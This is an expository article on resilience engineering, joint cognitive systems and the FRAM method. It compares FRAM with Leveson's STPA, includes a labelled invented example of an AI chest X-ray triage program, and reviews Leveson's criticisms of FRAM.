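# Resilience engineering and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) for human-AI systems

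## Joint cognitive systems and resilience engineering

Resilience engineering is the study and design of a system's capacity to adjust before, during and after expected and unexpected conditions. The systems are mostly workplaces, such as cockpits, control rooms, hospital wards, railways and the teams that keep large software services running. The field's main modelling method is the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Analysts use it to describe an activity as a set of linked functions and to examine how ordinary variation spreads among them. A well-known alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis for finding inadequate control, which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based on her own theory of accidents. Analysts now apply both methods to work that people share with automation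 and artificial intelligence. Both methods grew out of dissatisfaction with older ways of explaining accidents. In resilience engineering, much of that dissatisfaction came from the theory of joint cognitive systems, a theory about people and computers that is some twenty years older than the field.

### Person and machine as one unit

According to *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (Baxter, 2011), the spread of computers through industry had exposed three problems by the end of the 1970s. Industrial systems were growing more complex. Organisations were deploying new technology badly, with results that Baxter says included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The available models of people at work were mostly linear, and some treated a person as a fairly simple information processor.

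Meanwhile, automation was moving operators out of direct control and into supervision, maintenance and planning. The control engineer Jens Rasmussen observed this shift, as Flach (2017) recounts in *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*. Rasmussen expected that automation would meet situations for which its designers had written no adequate rule, and that supervisors would then have to improvise one. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator, because a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate.

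Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods responded by changing the unit of study. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, a reprint of their 1983 paper), they object to treating people and machines at work as a mechanism that an analyst can take apart. They propose the concept of a cognitive system, an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. A person clearly fits this definition. In a passage that Flach quotes, Hollnagel and Woods say that machines fit it "potentially if not actually" and that a person and a machine together certainly do.

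Hollnagel (2007) later gave a shorter test, under which a system is cognitive if it can control what it does. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of which is cognitive. An analyst studying a person who works with an AI program need not settle whether the program thinks, because the person already satisfies the definition. Baxter explains that the boundary of the joint system depends on its purpose and on the focus of the analysis. An analysis of one landing might cover two pilots and the aircraft's automation, while an analysis of the spacing of arrivals would also have to include air traffic control.

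A 2012 landing accident in Moscow illustrates how the choice of unit of analysis affects an investigation. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how a Tupolev aircraft touched down softly and a little later than usual in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft, are dangerous in flight, so they would not deploy without the switches' signal. The crew had little runway left and, expecting the reversers to deploy as usual, applied high engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, the power drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

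Leveson and Thomas count this accident among those that no component failure explains, and the crew acted on an expectation that ordinary landings had borne out. An investigator who treats the crew and the automation as one joint cognitive system asks how the whole system lost control of the aircraft's speed, rather than whether to blame the crew for adding power too early or the designers for trusting the switches. The crew knew that they were on the ground, but the automation had no signal to that effect, and the crew did not realise that the reversers were still shut. This does not clear the pilots, but "pilot error" is an incomplete answer because another crew with the same expectation could have done the same thing.

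The change of unit also matters for design, and the early literature already considered AI. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, examines an imagined expert system, a program that offers solutions in some specialist field. The user gathers the data, the program returns an answer, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its builders judge it by how often the program is right. Woods objects that the user is responsible for the outcome but has only those two practical options. Some users will reject every answer. Others will stop overriding the program because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Catching the program's errors also takes expertise, which users may lose if they no longer practise. He quotes an account of a layout program that completed a circuit except for five wires. The engineer who had to finish it did not know why the program had placed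 anything where it had, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

Woods would instead judge whether the pair performs better than either member could alone. He draws on mathematical models of an automated detector and a human monitor working in series. In signal detection theory, a detector's sensitivity is how well it separates real events from noise, and its response criterion is how much evidence it needs before it raises an alarm. In the models, even a sensitive detector quickly loses its value as evidence for the person if its criterion is biased for or against alarms, and the pair can then do worse than the machine alone. Woods reasoned mainly from models and an invented case, so his article is better evidence that the pair's performance needs measuring than of how real pairs perform.

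### From joint systems to resilience

In the 2000s Hollnagel and Woods applied this way of thinking to safety. Fourteen researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004 for the first symposium on resilience engineering. A book followed in 2006, edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, who later became a critic. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) says that safety work had reached an impasse by then. Specialists had widened their attention from technology to people and then to organisations, but few of their accident models had developed to match, and most still followed a line from cause to effect.

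The case for a different approach rests on Hollnagel's (2008) view, in *From protection to resilience*, that most systems of interest to industrial safety are no longer tractable. A system is tractable if its principles of functioning are known, its description does not contain too many details, the description can be produced fairly quickly, and the system does not change in the meantime. Nobody can write complete procedures for a system that nobody can fully describe, so the people working in it must adapt the procedures they have to unforeseen conditions. Because time and resources are finite, their adjustments are approximate.

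Hollnagel therefore considers performance variability (ordinary differences in how and when people and organisations deliver their results) both unavoidable and useful. The same adjustments produce good outcomes and, in unlucky combinations, bad ones, so a manager who tried to eliminate them would lose the good outcomes too. He recommends that managers monitor variability, damp it where it threatens to get out of control and amplify it where it helps. He does not extend this to hardware, which he thinks people must configure, operate and maintain according to meticulous instructions.

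He also names four abilities that a resilient system must have, and later work in the field keeps returning to them:

- **Respond.** The system can meet regular and irregular threats, adapting its prepared responses to the needs and resources of the moment.
- **Monitor.** It keeps track of what is going on, including its own performance, and reviews from time to time what it is watching, so that habit does not decide.
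- **Anticipate.** It looks past the near future to disruptions and pressures that may come in the medium or long term.
- **Learn.** It draws on experience, which means deciding which data to learn from, when to do so, and whether the lesson should change procedures, roles or the organisation itself.

These abilities belong to the whole system. A hospital could buy software that monitors patients very well and yet be poor at monitoring if nobody checked whether the alarms still matched the patients on the ward.

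### Work-as-imagined, work-as-done and the two safeties

If people normally adjust how they work, a procedure is an unreliable guide to what they do. Resilience engineers therefore separate work-as-imagined, which is work as designers, managers and procedures describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people carry it out. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the confidence that the two will match to early twentieth-century scientific management. Its time-and-motion studies broke tasks into parts and prescribed the best way to do each one, which worked well enough on a production line.

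Their counterexample comes from the emergency department. A clinical guideline on a common complaint such as headache or asthma may run to fifty pages or more. A doctor who read it all and applied everything in it to every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone, so doctors use the parts they judge important. Hollnagel calls this balance between getting work done and doing it completely, when time is limited, the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. The example is an illustration, not a field observation, and it doesn't establish where a sensible doctor should stop reading, but it shows why a gap between the guideline and what a ward does is not proof of negligence.

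Hollnagel's best-known terms, Safety-I and Safety-II, come from the same argument. He set them out in a 2013 paper and a 2014 book, according to *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer in Safety+Health magazine. Safety-I defines safety as few things going wrong, so specialists look for failures, find their causes, and remove those causes or put up barriers. Safety-II defines safety as many things going right, which depends on a system's ability to function as required under varying conditions. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Safety-I directs attention to the one failure and does little to explain how people succeeded the other 9,999 times. Hollnagel and his colleagues want to combine the two approaches, and accept that Safety-I methods are adequate for many adverse events.

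The names "Safety-I" and "Safety-II" both come from one side of the debate. Few safety engineers would have said they practised "Safety-I", and Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, denies that the description resembles what they do. Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, prefer the terms "centralized control" and "guided adaptability". These have the advantage of describing what managers do. Managers using centralized control align people with a plan, while those using guided adaptability help people adapt when the plan no longer covers the situation.

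### STAMP and STPA

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), losses result from inadequate control over hazards, whether or not any component fails. A controller, human or automatic, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) explains as the controller's beliefs about the process. STPA is a four-step hazard analysis based on STAMP, and the Moscow landing can serve as an example.

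1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. An aircraft leaving its designated runway is a hazard.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who or what commands what, and which feedback comes back.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** They look for commands that lead to a hazard because a controller gives them, fails to give them, mistimes them or applies them for the wrong duration. High engine power with the reversers shut is one.
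4. **Loss scenarios.** They explain why a controller might issue such a command, or why a safe command might have no effect. Moscow has both: the crew believed the reversers would open, and the system did not deploy them.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the four steps and adds a more formal way to write scenarios and find gaps among them.

STPA is used to analyse how control can be inadequate, whereas resilience engineering is the study of how adjustments normally make work succeed but sometimes combine badly. Their vocabulary can make the two look further apart than they are. Hollnagel writes that safety cannot be managed through constraints, while Leveson and Thomas make enforcing constraints central to STAMP. But a typical system-level constraint in their handbook, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, specifies a condition to maintain and leaves the means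 open. Hollnagel objects to attempts to suppress variation in normal work, and he himself calls safety management a kind of control. Hollnagel and colleagues nonetheless class STAMP with the Safety-I models, on the ground that its analysis works back from consequences to causes.

A more practical difference is where the analyst begins. For the Moscow landing, an STPA analyst would start from the hazard of leaving the runway and work back through commands and feedback. A resilience engineer would start with the landings that ended well and ask how often crews touch down softly in a crosswind, how far they rely on the reversers opening, and how soon they add power when the runway is short. FRAM models how habits like these, each harmless on most days, could combine to send an aircraft into an embankment.

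## How a functional resonance analysis is carried out

### From accident model to analysis method

Hollnagel began developing FRAM around 2000 and published the first description in 2004, when the letters stood for "Functional Resonance Accident Model". *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, traces the name to the method's beginnings in safety research, which then mostly meant research on accidents. The method rests on a broader idea from 1983, when Hollnagel argued that a theory of human action must explain correct performance and error by the same mechanisms, since performance is usually correct.

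FRAM's users, who call themselves the FRAMily, began holding yearly meetings in 2007. They came to see FRAM as a way of making models rather than a model itself, and thought it could describe any complex work that people and technology do together, whether or not something had gone wrong. Hollnagel reflected this change in the title of a 2008 talk, *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*. His 2012 book sets out the method under the new name.

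The difference between a method and a model matters to Hollnagel because he thinks analysts tend to find whatever their model contains. Someone who assumes that accidents are chains of causes, for example, will look for a chain. In his practical handbook *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) maintains that FRAM has no built-in model of this kind and assumes nothing about how a system is organised or what causes what. This claim is too strong, because anyone who uses FRAM has already accepted that work consists of functions, that a handful of relations can link them, and that outcomes arise from people's adjustments. Hollnagel concedes part of this when he allows that a different set of relations might work as well. It is more defensible to say that FRAM users do not have to arrange functions in a hierarchy or a fixed sequence before they have found out how the work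 is done.

### Four principles

The principle of equivalence holds that successes and failures have the same origins. People choose an action for the result they expect, and only the actual result shows whether they chose well. An investigator who later calls the action an error is judging the same action by its result. The FRAM website's glossary (2016) treats hardware differently. It describes technical components as bimodal, meaning that they either work or fail, whereas people and organisations do better or worse without ever failing completely.

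The principle of approximate adjustments is Hollnagel's argument that people in intractable systems must adapt their work and can do so only roughly. These rough adjustments are usually good enough, partly because colleagues know what to expect and compensate.

According to the principle of emergence, the variability of one function is rarely large enough to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction, but the variability of several functions can combine to produce an effect out of proportion to any one of them. Hollnagel's 2008 slides give the example of millions of drivers who habitually keep safety margins that are slightly too small. Almost always nothing happens, but occasionally the small margin coincides with another driver's unusual manoeuvre.

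The fourth principle, functional resonance, gives the method its name. In physics, small forces that repeat at a structure's natural frequency can make it swing violently. Hollnagel's slides show London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed badly as people walked across. By analogy, functional resonance is the noticeable variability that emerges when the everyday variations of several functions, each unnoticeable on its own, interact. He does not call it random, because people respond to events and to each other in fairly regular ways.

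The analogy with physical resonance is limited. A function such as "triage a patient" has no natural frequency, and the standard method has no equation for predicting how large the variability will be. Hollnagel calls FRAM more qualitative than quantitative because there is no accepted way to express variability in numbers, although other researchers have since added numerical scoring. In an ordinary FRAM analysis, the analyst proposes resonance as an explanation but does not measure it.

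### Functions, aspects and couplings

An analysis has four steps. The analyst identifies the functions, describes how their outputs vary, works out how that variability combines, and proposes ways to manage it.

A function is something that a person, an organisation or a machine does to produce a result, and analysts name it with a verb, such as "triage a patient" or "start a pump". Hollnagel advises them to begin with four to six main functions and to cover the whole activity before detailing any part of it. The information should come mainly from people who do the work. He suggests asking them about routine, such as how they know they can begin, what they do when something is missing and what they normally take for granted. He thinks questions about failures would lead people to pass over the habits that matter.

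McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018), in *Participatory design of an improvement intervention*, followed this approach to study how Scottish family doctors, nurses and telephone staff deal with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They held fifteen interviews, checked the accounts against patient records, and identified fourteen functions to study, all of which varied in their output. An analyst working only from the telephone service's written question-and-answer algorithm would have missed some of what its staff did. One staff member called the algorithm "only a guide" and described asking callers to hold the phone near the patient so that staff could hear the breathing.

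The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects, always with nouns:

- Input: what the function works on or transforms, or the signal that starts it.
- Output: the result, which may be a material, a piece of information, a decision or some other change of state.
- Precondition: a state that must hold before the function can begin, but that does not itself start it.
- Resource: something the function needs or uses up while it runs, such as staff, blood plasma, software or skill.
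- Control: whatever supervises or regulates the function, including plans, procedures, algorithms and other people's expectations.
- Time: any constraint on when the function starts, when it finishes or how long it lasts.

In McNab and colleagues' function "perform clinical assessment", the patient's arrival at the consulting room is the input, a booked appointment is the precondition, a thermometer and a stethoscope are resources, guidelines are the control, and the ten-minute consultation is the time. Some of these labels are debatable, but Hollnagel says it is not necessarily critical whether a team calls something an input or a precondition, as long as it appears somewhere in the model.

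A coupling exists wherever the output of one function appears under the same name as a different aspect of another function. Free software called the FRAM Model Visualiser draws these couplings automatically. It also enforces a rule that every output must be used by some function and every other aspect must be supplied by one. In Hollnagel's example of cooking instant noodles, the function "wait until tender" has a time aspect, two to three minutes, but no function in his first draft supplies that figure, so he has to add one, "read the instructions". A model that describes only inputs and outputs is just a flow chart. The other four aspects add the dependencies that flow charts usually leave out.

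A model built under this rule could grow forever, since every new function has aspects of its own. To limit this growth, the analyst treats some functions as background functions, assuming that they are stable for the period under study and describing only what they supply or receive. Foreground functions are those whose variation may affect the outcome. If a background function turns out to vary, the analyst must move it to the foreground and extend the model to explain the variation.

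The finished model contains the potential couplings, which are all the ways one function could depend on another. To study a particular day or scenario, the analyst makes an instantiation, which contains only the couplings active under those conditions. The analyst can tell which functions come earlier (upstream) and which come later (downstream) only after making the instantiation.

### How variability arises and spreads

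Analysts focus on variation in a function's output. If two nurses take blood in different ways but produce identical samples, the difference matters little to the analysis. The output can vary in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). Precision depends on the function that receives the output. A scribbled note may be precise enough for a colleague who was in the room but not for the night shift. For more detailed analysis, the glossary lists ten dimensions, including duration, direction, speed and sequence.

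Hollnagel gives three sources for this variation. Internal variability arises within the function itself, from causes such as fatigue in a person, poor communication in an organisation, or worn parts or poorly understood software in a machine. External variability comes from working conditions, such as commercial pressure or bad maintenance. The third source, which he considers the main one, is the output of upstream functions. By default he assumes that technological functions vary little, human functions vary quickly and widely, and organisational functions vary slowly but widely. How an AI program should fit into this scheme is a separate question.

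Earlier versions of FRAM handled working conditions differently. In *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, Hollnagel (2013) studied a Swedish nuclear plant that was merging the organisations of two reactors. He rated eleven common conditions as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable, then read the likely variability from a table. Resources, training, communication and available time were relevant to the function "planning", and he rated all four inadequate. The table assigned high variability to training and time, so he concluded that planning might vary a great deal. This procedure is quick, but its result depends on the variability levels assumed in the table. Minutes of a 2009 FRAM workshop already describe the conditions as only a starting point, and in the current method analysts represent them as background functions, with couplings like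 any other function.

Once the analyst knows how an output varies, the next task is to judge what it does downstream. Variability may shrink on the way, which is damping, or grow, which is amplification. Hollnagel's rules for precision are simple:

- A precise output does not increase the receiving function's variability and may reduce it.
- An acceptable output is usable after some adjustment, so it may increase variability.
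- An imprecise output needs interpreting or checking, which typically increases variability because it takes time and resources from other work.

A late output similarly leaves the functions that follow with less time, and one that arrives too late to use is as bad as none.

The effect also depends on which aspect the output reaches. At the nuclear plant, if the plan is an input or precondition of a maintenance job and arrives late, the job may not be able to start on time. If the plan is the control of the job and contains a mistake, the job may start on time but go wrong. The definitions of the aspects suggest similar effects elsewhere. If a precondition is missing, staff can wait, which passes on the delay, or begin without it, as Hollnagel notes people sometimes do. A late or insufficient resource need not stop a function that has already begun, but may slow it or lower its quality. A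 wrong deadline affects the time aspect and can make people hurry unnecessarily or finish too late.

None of this determines the result, since the receiving function may have slack. *Quantify resilience enhancement of UTS through exploiting connect community* (Bellini et al., 2017), a study of urban transport systems, calls this damping capacity and gives the example of a department that brings in extra staff to make up for a late delivery. A department with no spare staff would be held up. The paper presents damping capacity as an extension of FRAM, but analysts already need to judge how much variability a function can absorb, and the concept makes that judgement explicit.

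Variability can also feed back into working conditions. A badly performed function may take more staff time, leaving less for other functions, even those not directly coupled to it. Hollnagel thought tracing all of this by hand would be too complex and recommended software.

### An invented example: ranking chest X-rays

The numbers in this illustrative example are invented. A hospital uses an AI program to score the urgency of chest X-rays from 0 to 100. Any image that reaches the threshold, normally 70, goes to the top of the radiologists' worklist with a flag, and the radiologists read the others in order of arrival. When they find something urgent, such as a collapsed lung, they must telephone the ward within an hour of the X-ray.

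The table describes five foreground functions. An asterisk marks anything that comes from a background function, such as "request X-ray", "staff department" or "set department rules".

| Function | Input | Output | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire image | X-ray request* | Chest image | Confirmed identity* | Radiographer* | Imaging protocol* | – |
| Rank worklist | Chest image | Ranked worklist | – | – | Model and threshold | – |
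| Read image | Chest image | Urgent finding; completed reading | – | Radiologists* | Ranked worklist | – |
| Report urgent finding | Urgent finding | Telephoned warning | – | Ward contact list* | – | One-hour limit* |
| Maintain model and threshold | Monthly review date* | Model and threshold | – | Completed readings | Target share of flagged images* | – |

The telephoned warning goes to another background function, "treat patient". Matching the names gives six couplings among the five foreground functions. For instance, the chest image is an input to both the program and the radiologist. The worklist is a control on reading because it determines which image the radiologist opens next. The couplings also form a loop, because completed readings go to the analyst who maintains the program, and the program's threshold shapes the next worklist.

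On an ordinary day, twenty-four chest X-rays arrive each hour, and two radiologists read twelve each. About sixteen images are usually waiting, so an unflagged image waits around forty minutes. At 14:00 a radiographer X-rays a patient with a collapsed lung who cannot sit up, so she takes the picture with the patient lying down, at a slight angle. A radiologist can read it easily, but the program gives it 72 points instead of the 80 it would have given an upright image of the same chest. The margin above the threshold is large enough to damp this loss, so the image is still flagged, and a radiologist opens it within five minutes and telephones the ward.

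**A day with a missed case.** Some weeks later, another patient with a collapsed lung cannot sit up. The radiographer takes the same kind of image at 14:00, and it scores 72 again, but two other things have changed slightly. At the last monthly review, the analyst raised the threshold from 70 to 75 because the share of flagged images had risen above the hospital's target. And at noon, one radiologist left to help another department for the afternoon. Her colleague still reads twelve images an hour while twenty-four arrive, so by 14:00 the list has grown from sixteen images to forty. The patient's image is now below the threshold, so it joins the end of the list without a flag and waits three hours and twenty minutes. The radiologist finds the collapsed lung at about 17:20 and telephones at once, more than two hours past the limit.

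Any two of these variations would have been harmless without the third. If both radiologists had been working, one of them would have read the image in about forty minutes, which is within the limit. If the threshold had not been raised, the score of 72 would have been high enough for a flag. If the patient had been upright, the score would have been 80, high enough for a flag even with the raised threshold.

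Tracing the aspects shows how the variations combined. The angled image was an input to "rank worklist", and the new threshold was a control on it. The resulting worklist was on time but imprecise, and because it served as the control on reading, the radiologist worked steadily through the images in the wrong order. This repeats the pattern of the nuclear plant's mistaken plan. The misplaced image led to a long delay because one of the two readers, a resource for reading, was absent. This made the wait five times as long, rather than twice as long, because the list had been growing for two hours before the patient's image joined it.

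The program did not malfunction. It would give this image 72 points every time, so it is as stable as Hollnagel's default assumption leads an analyst to expect. But its output was imprecise for the person who relied on it. Staffing was also assumed to be stable, since "staff department" was a background function. An analyst who learns that radiologists often cover for other departments has to move that function to the foreground and find out what takes them away from their own department.

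Hollnagel's description of such outcomes as non-causal is harder to accept. Every link here is ordinary cause and effect, and once somebody has named the three conditions, a conventional fault tree could join them with an AND gate. In practice, the methods differ in what the analyst thinks to include. A list of component failures is unlikely to contain a patient who cannot sit up, a permitted change of threshold, or a colleague who is helping next door. An STPA analyst could well reach the same case by working backward from the unsafe control action "the program does not flag an urgent image" and asking why that might happen and why nobody noticed in time.

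Drawing the diagram also does not reveal the combination. An output can arrive early, on time or late, with one of three grades of precision, or not arrive at all, which makes ten possibilities. Five functions with one output each therefore give 100,000 combinations. Analysts must choose which scenarios to work through, and Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings. "Read image" is part of four of the six couplings in this example, so it is a sensible place to start, but someone still has to know or guess that the department sometimes has only one radiologist.

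### Managing the variability

Hollnagel recommends eliminating a risk where possible and otherwise damping the variability behind it, which lets people adjust under more controlled conditions. His introductory slides, *FRAM* (2017), list performance indicators, barriers and design changes as ways to do this.

For the X-ray department, a useful indicator would be the expected wait for an unflagged image. This is the number of images waiting divided by the number read per hour. When the radiologist left at noon, sixteen images were waiting and the one person still reading could read twelve an hour, so the expected wait rose to eighty minutes. That was over the one-hour limit, two hours before the patient was X-rayed. With an alert then, the department could have called the radiologist back or sent some of the images to another hospital. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across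 transfers of care* applies similar reasoning to patients who take insulin, using the variable functions in a FRAM model to identify measures that could give early warning during emergency admissions.

Another plausible remedy, moving any image to the top of the list once it has waited forty minutes, would barely help. On the bad day, every image ahead of the patient's would have reached forty minutes first and moved up too, so the radiologist would still have read them in order of arrival.

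A better barrier would be a rule that the threshold returns to 70 whenever only one radiologist is reading. This adds a coupling from staffing to the threshold, two things the hospital had been managing as if they were unrelated. Radiographers may already telephone the radiologist when they notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. The hospital could also give them a button that puts the patient's image at the top of the list, which would make these alerts quicker and more common.

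The most direct design change for the angled image is a separate, lower threshold for patients X-rayed lying down. Setting it at 67 would make up for the eight points that such images lose. But it would also flag more images, and the analyst originally raised the threshold because too many were being flagged. If the hospital kept its current target, the analyst could raise the new threshold too at the next monthly review.

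## The dispute over whether FRAM is a safety analysis

Leveson's objections to FRAM take up a few pages of *Safety III* (2020), her much longer attack on Safety-II. She works only from the two books on Safety-II that Hollnagel published in 2014 and 2018, to avoid blaming him for other people's versions of his ideas. She later rewrote the argument for hospitals in a white paper that MIT dates to January 2026. That version leaves out FRAM, so her case against the method rests on the 2020 paper, where she admits that she has no experience with FRAM and "cannot evaluate it". This admission weakens her remarks about how useful FRAM is in practice, but most of her objections concern definitions and logic and don't depend on experience with the method.

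### "Going right" as a definition of safety

Leveson argues that "goes right" is too vague to define safety. In her view, nobody can tell whether work went right in terms of safety until somebody has said what would count as going wrong. She uses examples such as a chemical plant that meets its daily quota while releasing toxic waste, or a factory that raises its output but gives its workers repetitive strain injuries. More things have gone right in both cases, but neither workplace is safer. Engineers avoid this problem by asking stakeholders which losses they will not accept, then working on the hazards that could lead to those losses.

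*The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) quotes Hollnagel's fuller definition before criticising it. This definition describes Safety-II as the capacity to succeed in both foreseen and unforeseen conditions, so that there are as many "intended and acceptable outcomes" as possible. A plant that poisons its neighbours does not produce acceptable outcomes, so the example does not refute this definition. But that is only because the word "acceptable" serves the same purpose as Leveson's list of losses, and someone still has to write that list.

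Her objection to the slogan is therefore sound, but it is weaker against FRAM itself, because users can describe how an output varies without calling the variation right or wrong. They do need a standard to draw conclusions about safety. In the X-ray example, the one-hour limit for telephoning the ward separated the good day from the bad one. FRAM's four steps don't include choosing such a standard, whereas STPA begins with one.

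### Learning from success

Leveson also thinks that success is a poor guide to safety. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it massively overdosed a patient, and none of the earlier treatments had revealed the design flaw. Following Rasmussen, she argues that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the boundary of safe behaviour and usually discover where it is by crossing it. If staff skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe, and a long run of good results makes them more confident while the risk stays the same or grows.

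Hollnagel, however, proposes studying how people get good results, not just counting them. Counting the shifts that ended without harm would lead to the overconfidence that Leveson fears, but describing how staff worked during those shifts could show that they were skipping a step.

A case in Leveson's hospital paper illustrates the difference. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. This type of operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, and everyone involved thought that someone else was giving it. Three such events had occurred at the hospital before investigators using Leveson's methods examined one. An analyst who had asked the staff about their ordinary routine might have discovered the confusion earlier. But the analyst would also have had to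 know that the new operation made a previously harmless omission dangerous, and a description of past successes would not have included that information.

Leveson is more convincing when she defends incident databases. Hollnagel suggests that one generic description of daily work and its expected variability can replace many individual reports. American aviation has collected voluntary reports from pilots and controllers since 1976, and Leveson credits them with changes to cockpit design that reduced human error. A few weeks of interviews are unlikely to reveal an event that a pilot experiences only once in a career.

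Rare failures can also matter a lot when many people are exposed. Cooper points out that 5,333 of roughly 125 million American workers died of injuries at work in 2019. At a survival rate of 99.9%, which sounds good, 125,000 would have died. This is a good reason to keep counting failures. Hollnagel does not oppose that, since he wants to combine Safety-II with the older methods.

### Whether FRAM contains an analysis

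Leveson compares FRAM diagrams with SADT (Structured Analysis and Design Technique), a notation from the 1960s that was renamed IDEF0 in 1981. SADT shows functions as rectangles with arrows for inputs, outputs, controls and resources. FRAM uses hexagons and adds time and preconditions, which Leveson says later versions of IDEF also covered. She reports that engineers found the earlier notations practical only for fairly simple business and manufacturing processes, and she doubts that FRAM would work better for an aircraft or a nuclear power plant.

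She called a FRAM diagram a specification and used "analysis" for something an engineer does to a specification afterwards. She knew of no analysis that anyone could run on a FRAM diagram. Generating every possible state would be hopeless for a large system. Her team's specification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system had at least 10^40 states. That specification did have a mathematical foundation, but she could not find one in FRAM.

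She is largely right about the notation, but drawing the functions is only the first of FRAM's four steps. The best answer to her charge is that working out how variability combines is the analysis. An SADT diagram could have shown most of the couplings in the X-ray department. It took further work to find that a score of 72 is flagged on one day and not on another, and that losing the flag delays the patient by over three hours when only one radiologist is reading.

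FRAM depends on judgement, but so does STPA, whose users have to imagine why a controller would give an unsafe command. If reliance on judgement disqualified FRAM as an analysis, it would disqualify STPA too.

A narrower version of Leveson's criticism is easier to defend. STPA's questions refer to a stated hazard, and a reviewer can check whether the team considered all four kinds of unsafe control action for every command. FRAM gives a reviewer no comparable way to check which of the possible combinations of variability an analyst considered, and there are 100,000 of these in the X-ray example.

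Leveson adds that she looked for a published FRAM model of a complex real system and found none. Hollnagel's study of the Swedish nuclear plant and McNab and colleagues' study of sepsis care had appeared by then. Both described real, complicated work, although neither modeled a whole plant or health service.

### Whether FRAM contains an accident model

Leveson rejects Hollnagel's claim that FRAM has no built-in model. She replies that its four principles are assumptions about how things happen, which is what engineers and scientists mean by a model. An analyst looking for accidents depends on some idea of what causes them, just as an engineer calculating a wing's lift depends on the physics of airflow. She is right, and FRAM's users would lose little by admitting it, since people can only question assumptions that someone has stated.

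She also thinks it is a poor model. Corrosion that weakens a tank is not an approximate adjustment, and neither is a brake fluid leak. Hollnagel could answer that his principles concern people and organisations, because he treats hardware as something that works or fails. A FRAM user can still include the brakes as a function, suppose their output is missing, and trace the effects. But the four principles would not explain the leak, so they cannot be a general theory of accidents.

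In practice, FRAM studies may also focus more on people than on equipment. Cooper cites a healthcare study by Raben and colleagues in which 39 of the 40 sources of variation related to staff behaviour. Staff behaviour may have been the main source of variation in that work, or the analysts may have paid too little attention to the equipment.

Leveson also charges that functional resonance is as linear as the models Hollnagel rejects, because one variation leads to the next until there is a loss. She notes that "nonlinear" has two meanings here. Hollnagel mostly uses it for effects out of proportion to their causes, while Leveson is concerned with whether causes run in a single sequence or can also be circular, as in feedback. A FRAM model can represent feedback. In the X-ray department, for example, completed readings influence the program's threshold, which influences the order of later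 readings. The charge is therefore wrong about the method, although an hour-by-hour account of a particular bad afternoon will still be a sequence.

The principle that successes and failures have the same origins leads to a similar misunderstanding. Leveson objects that if two results differ, their explanations must differ too. This is true of any two particular events. The program gave both patients with collapsed lungs a score of 72, and explaining why only one of them waited requires mentioning the higher threshold and the missing radiologist. Hollnagel's claim is about the kind of process, which was the same on both days. People and software were doing their normal work under slightly different conditions. Leveson considers this reading and accepts that a general assumption about causes is different from the causes of a particular loss, but she doubts that the assumption is useful.

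### Working backward from hazards

Leveson's most practical argument is that there are far too many ways to operate a complex system for anyone to check them all for danger. An analyst who starts from a short list of hazards can ignore everything that does not lead to one. As a warning about the alternative, she cites an analysis of component failures for the Space Shuttle, which worked forward from individual parts and produced 40,000 critical items.

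She also denies that an analyst has to understand everyday work first. If a valve left open after maintenance is dangerous, the operator must close it or the designers must make an open valve harmless, and nobody needs to study the rest of the maintenance to know this. But this reasoning works only if someone has already thought of the valve. It also does not explain why a competent operator would leave it open, which a design team needs to know before deciding whether a reminder would be enough.

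Hollnagel argues that people's adjustments are fairly regular and draw on a small number of recognisable shortcuts, so an analyst can describe the typical ones and work through selected combinations rather than every possibility. Leveson is sceptical because she has investigated many accidents in which the operators' behaviour made sense afterwards but would have been very hard to predict.

Working backward is the better way to limit a search, but the search can still be large. A fault tree also works backward from an unwanted event, and Leveson mentions one for part of an aircraft's electronics that ran to more than 2,000 pages. The search can also be incomplete, because the team still has to think of the reasons why a command might be unsafe.

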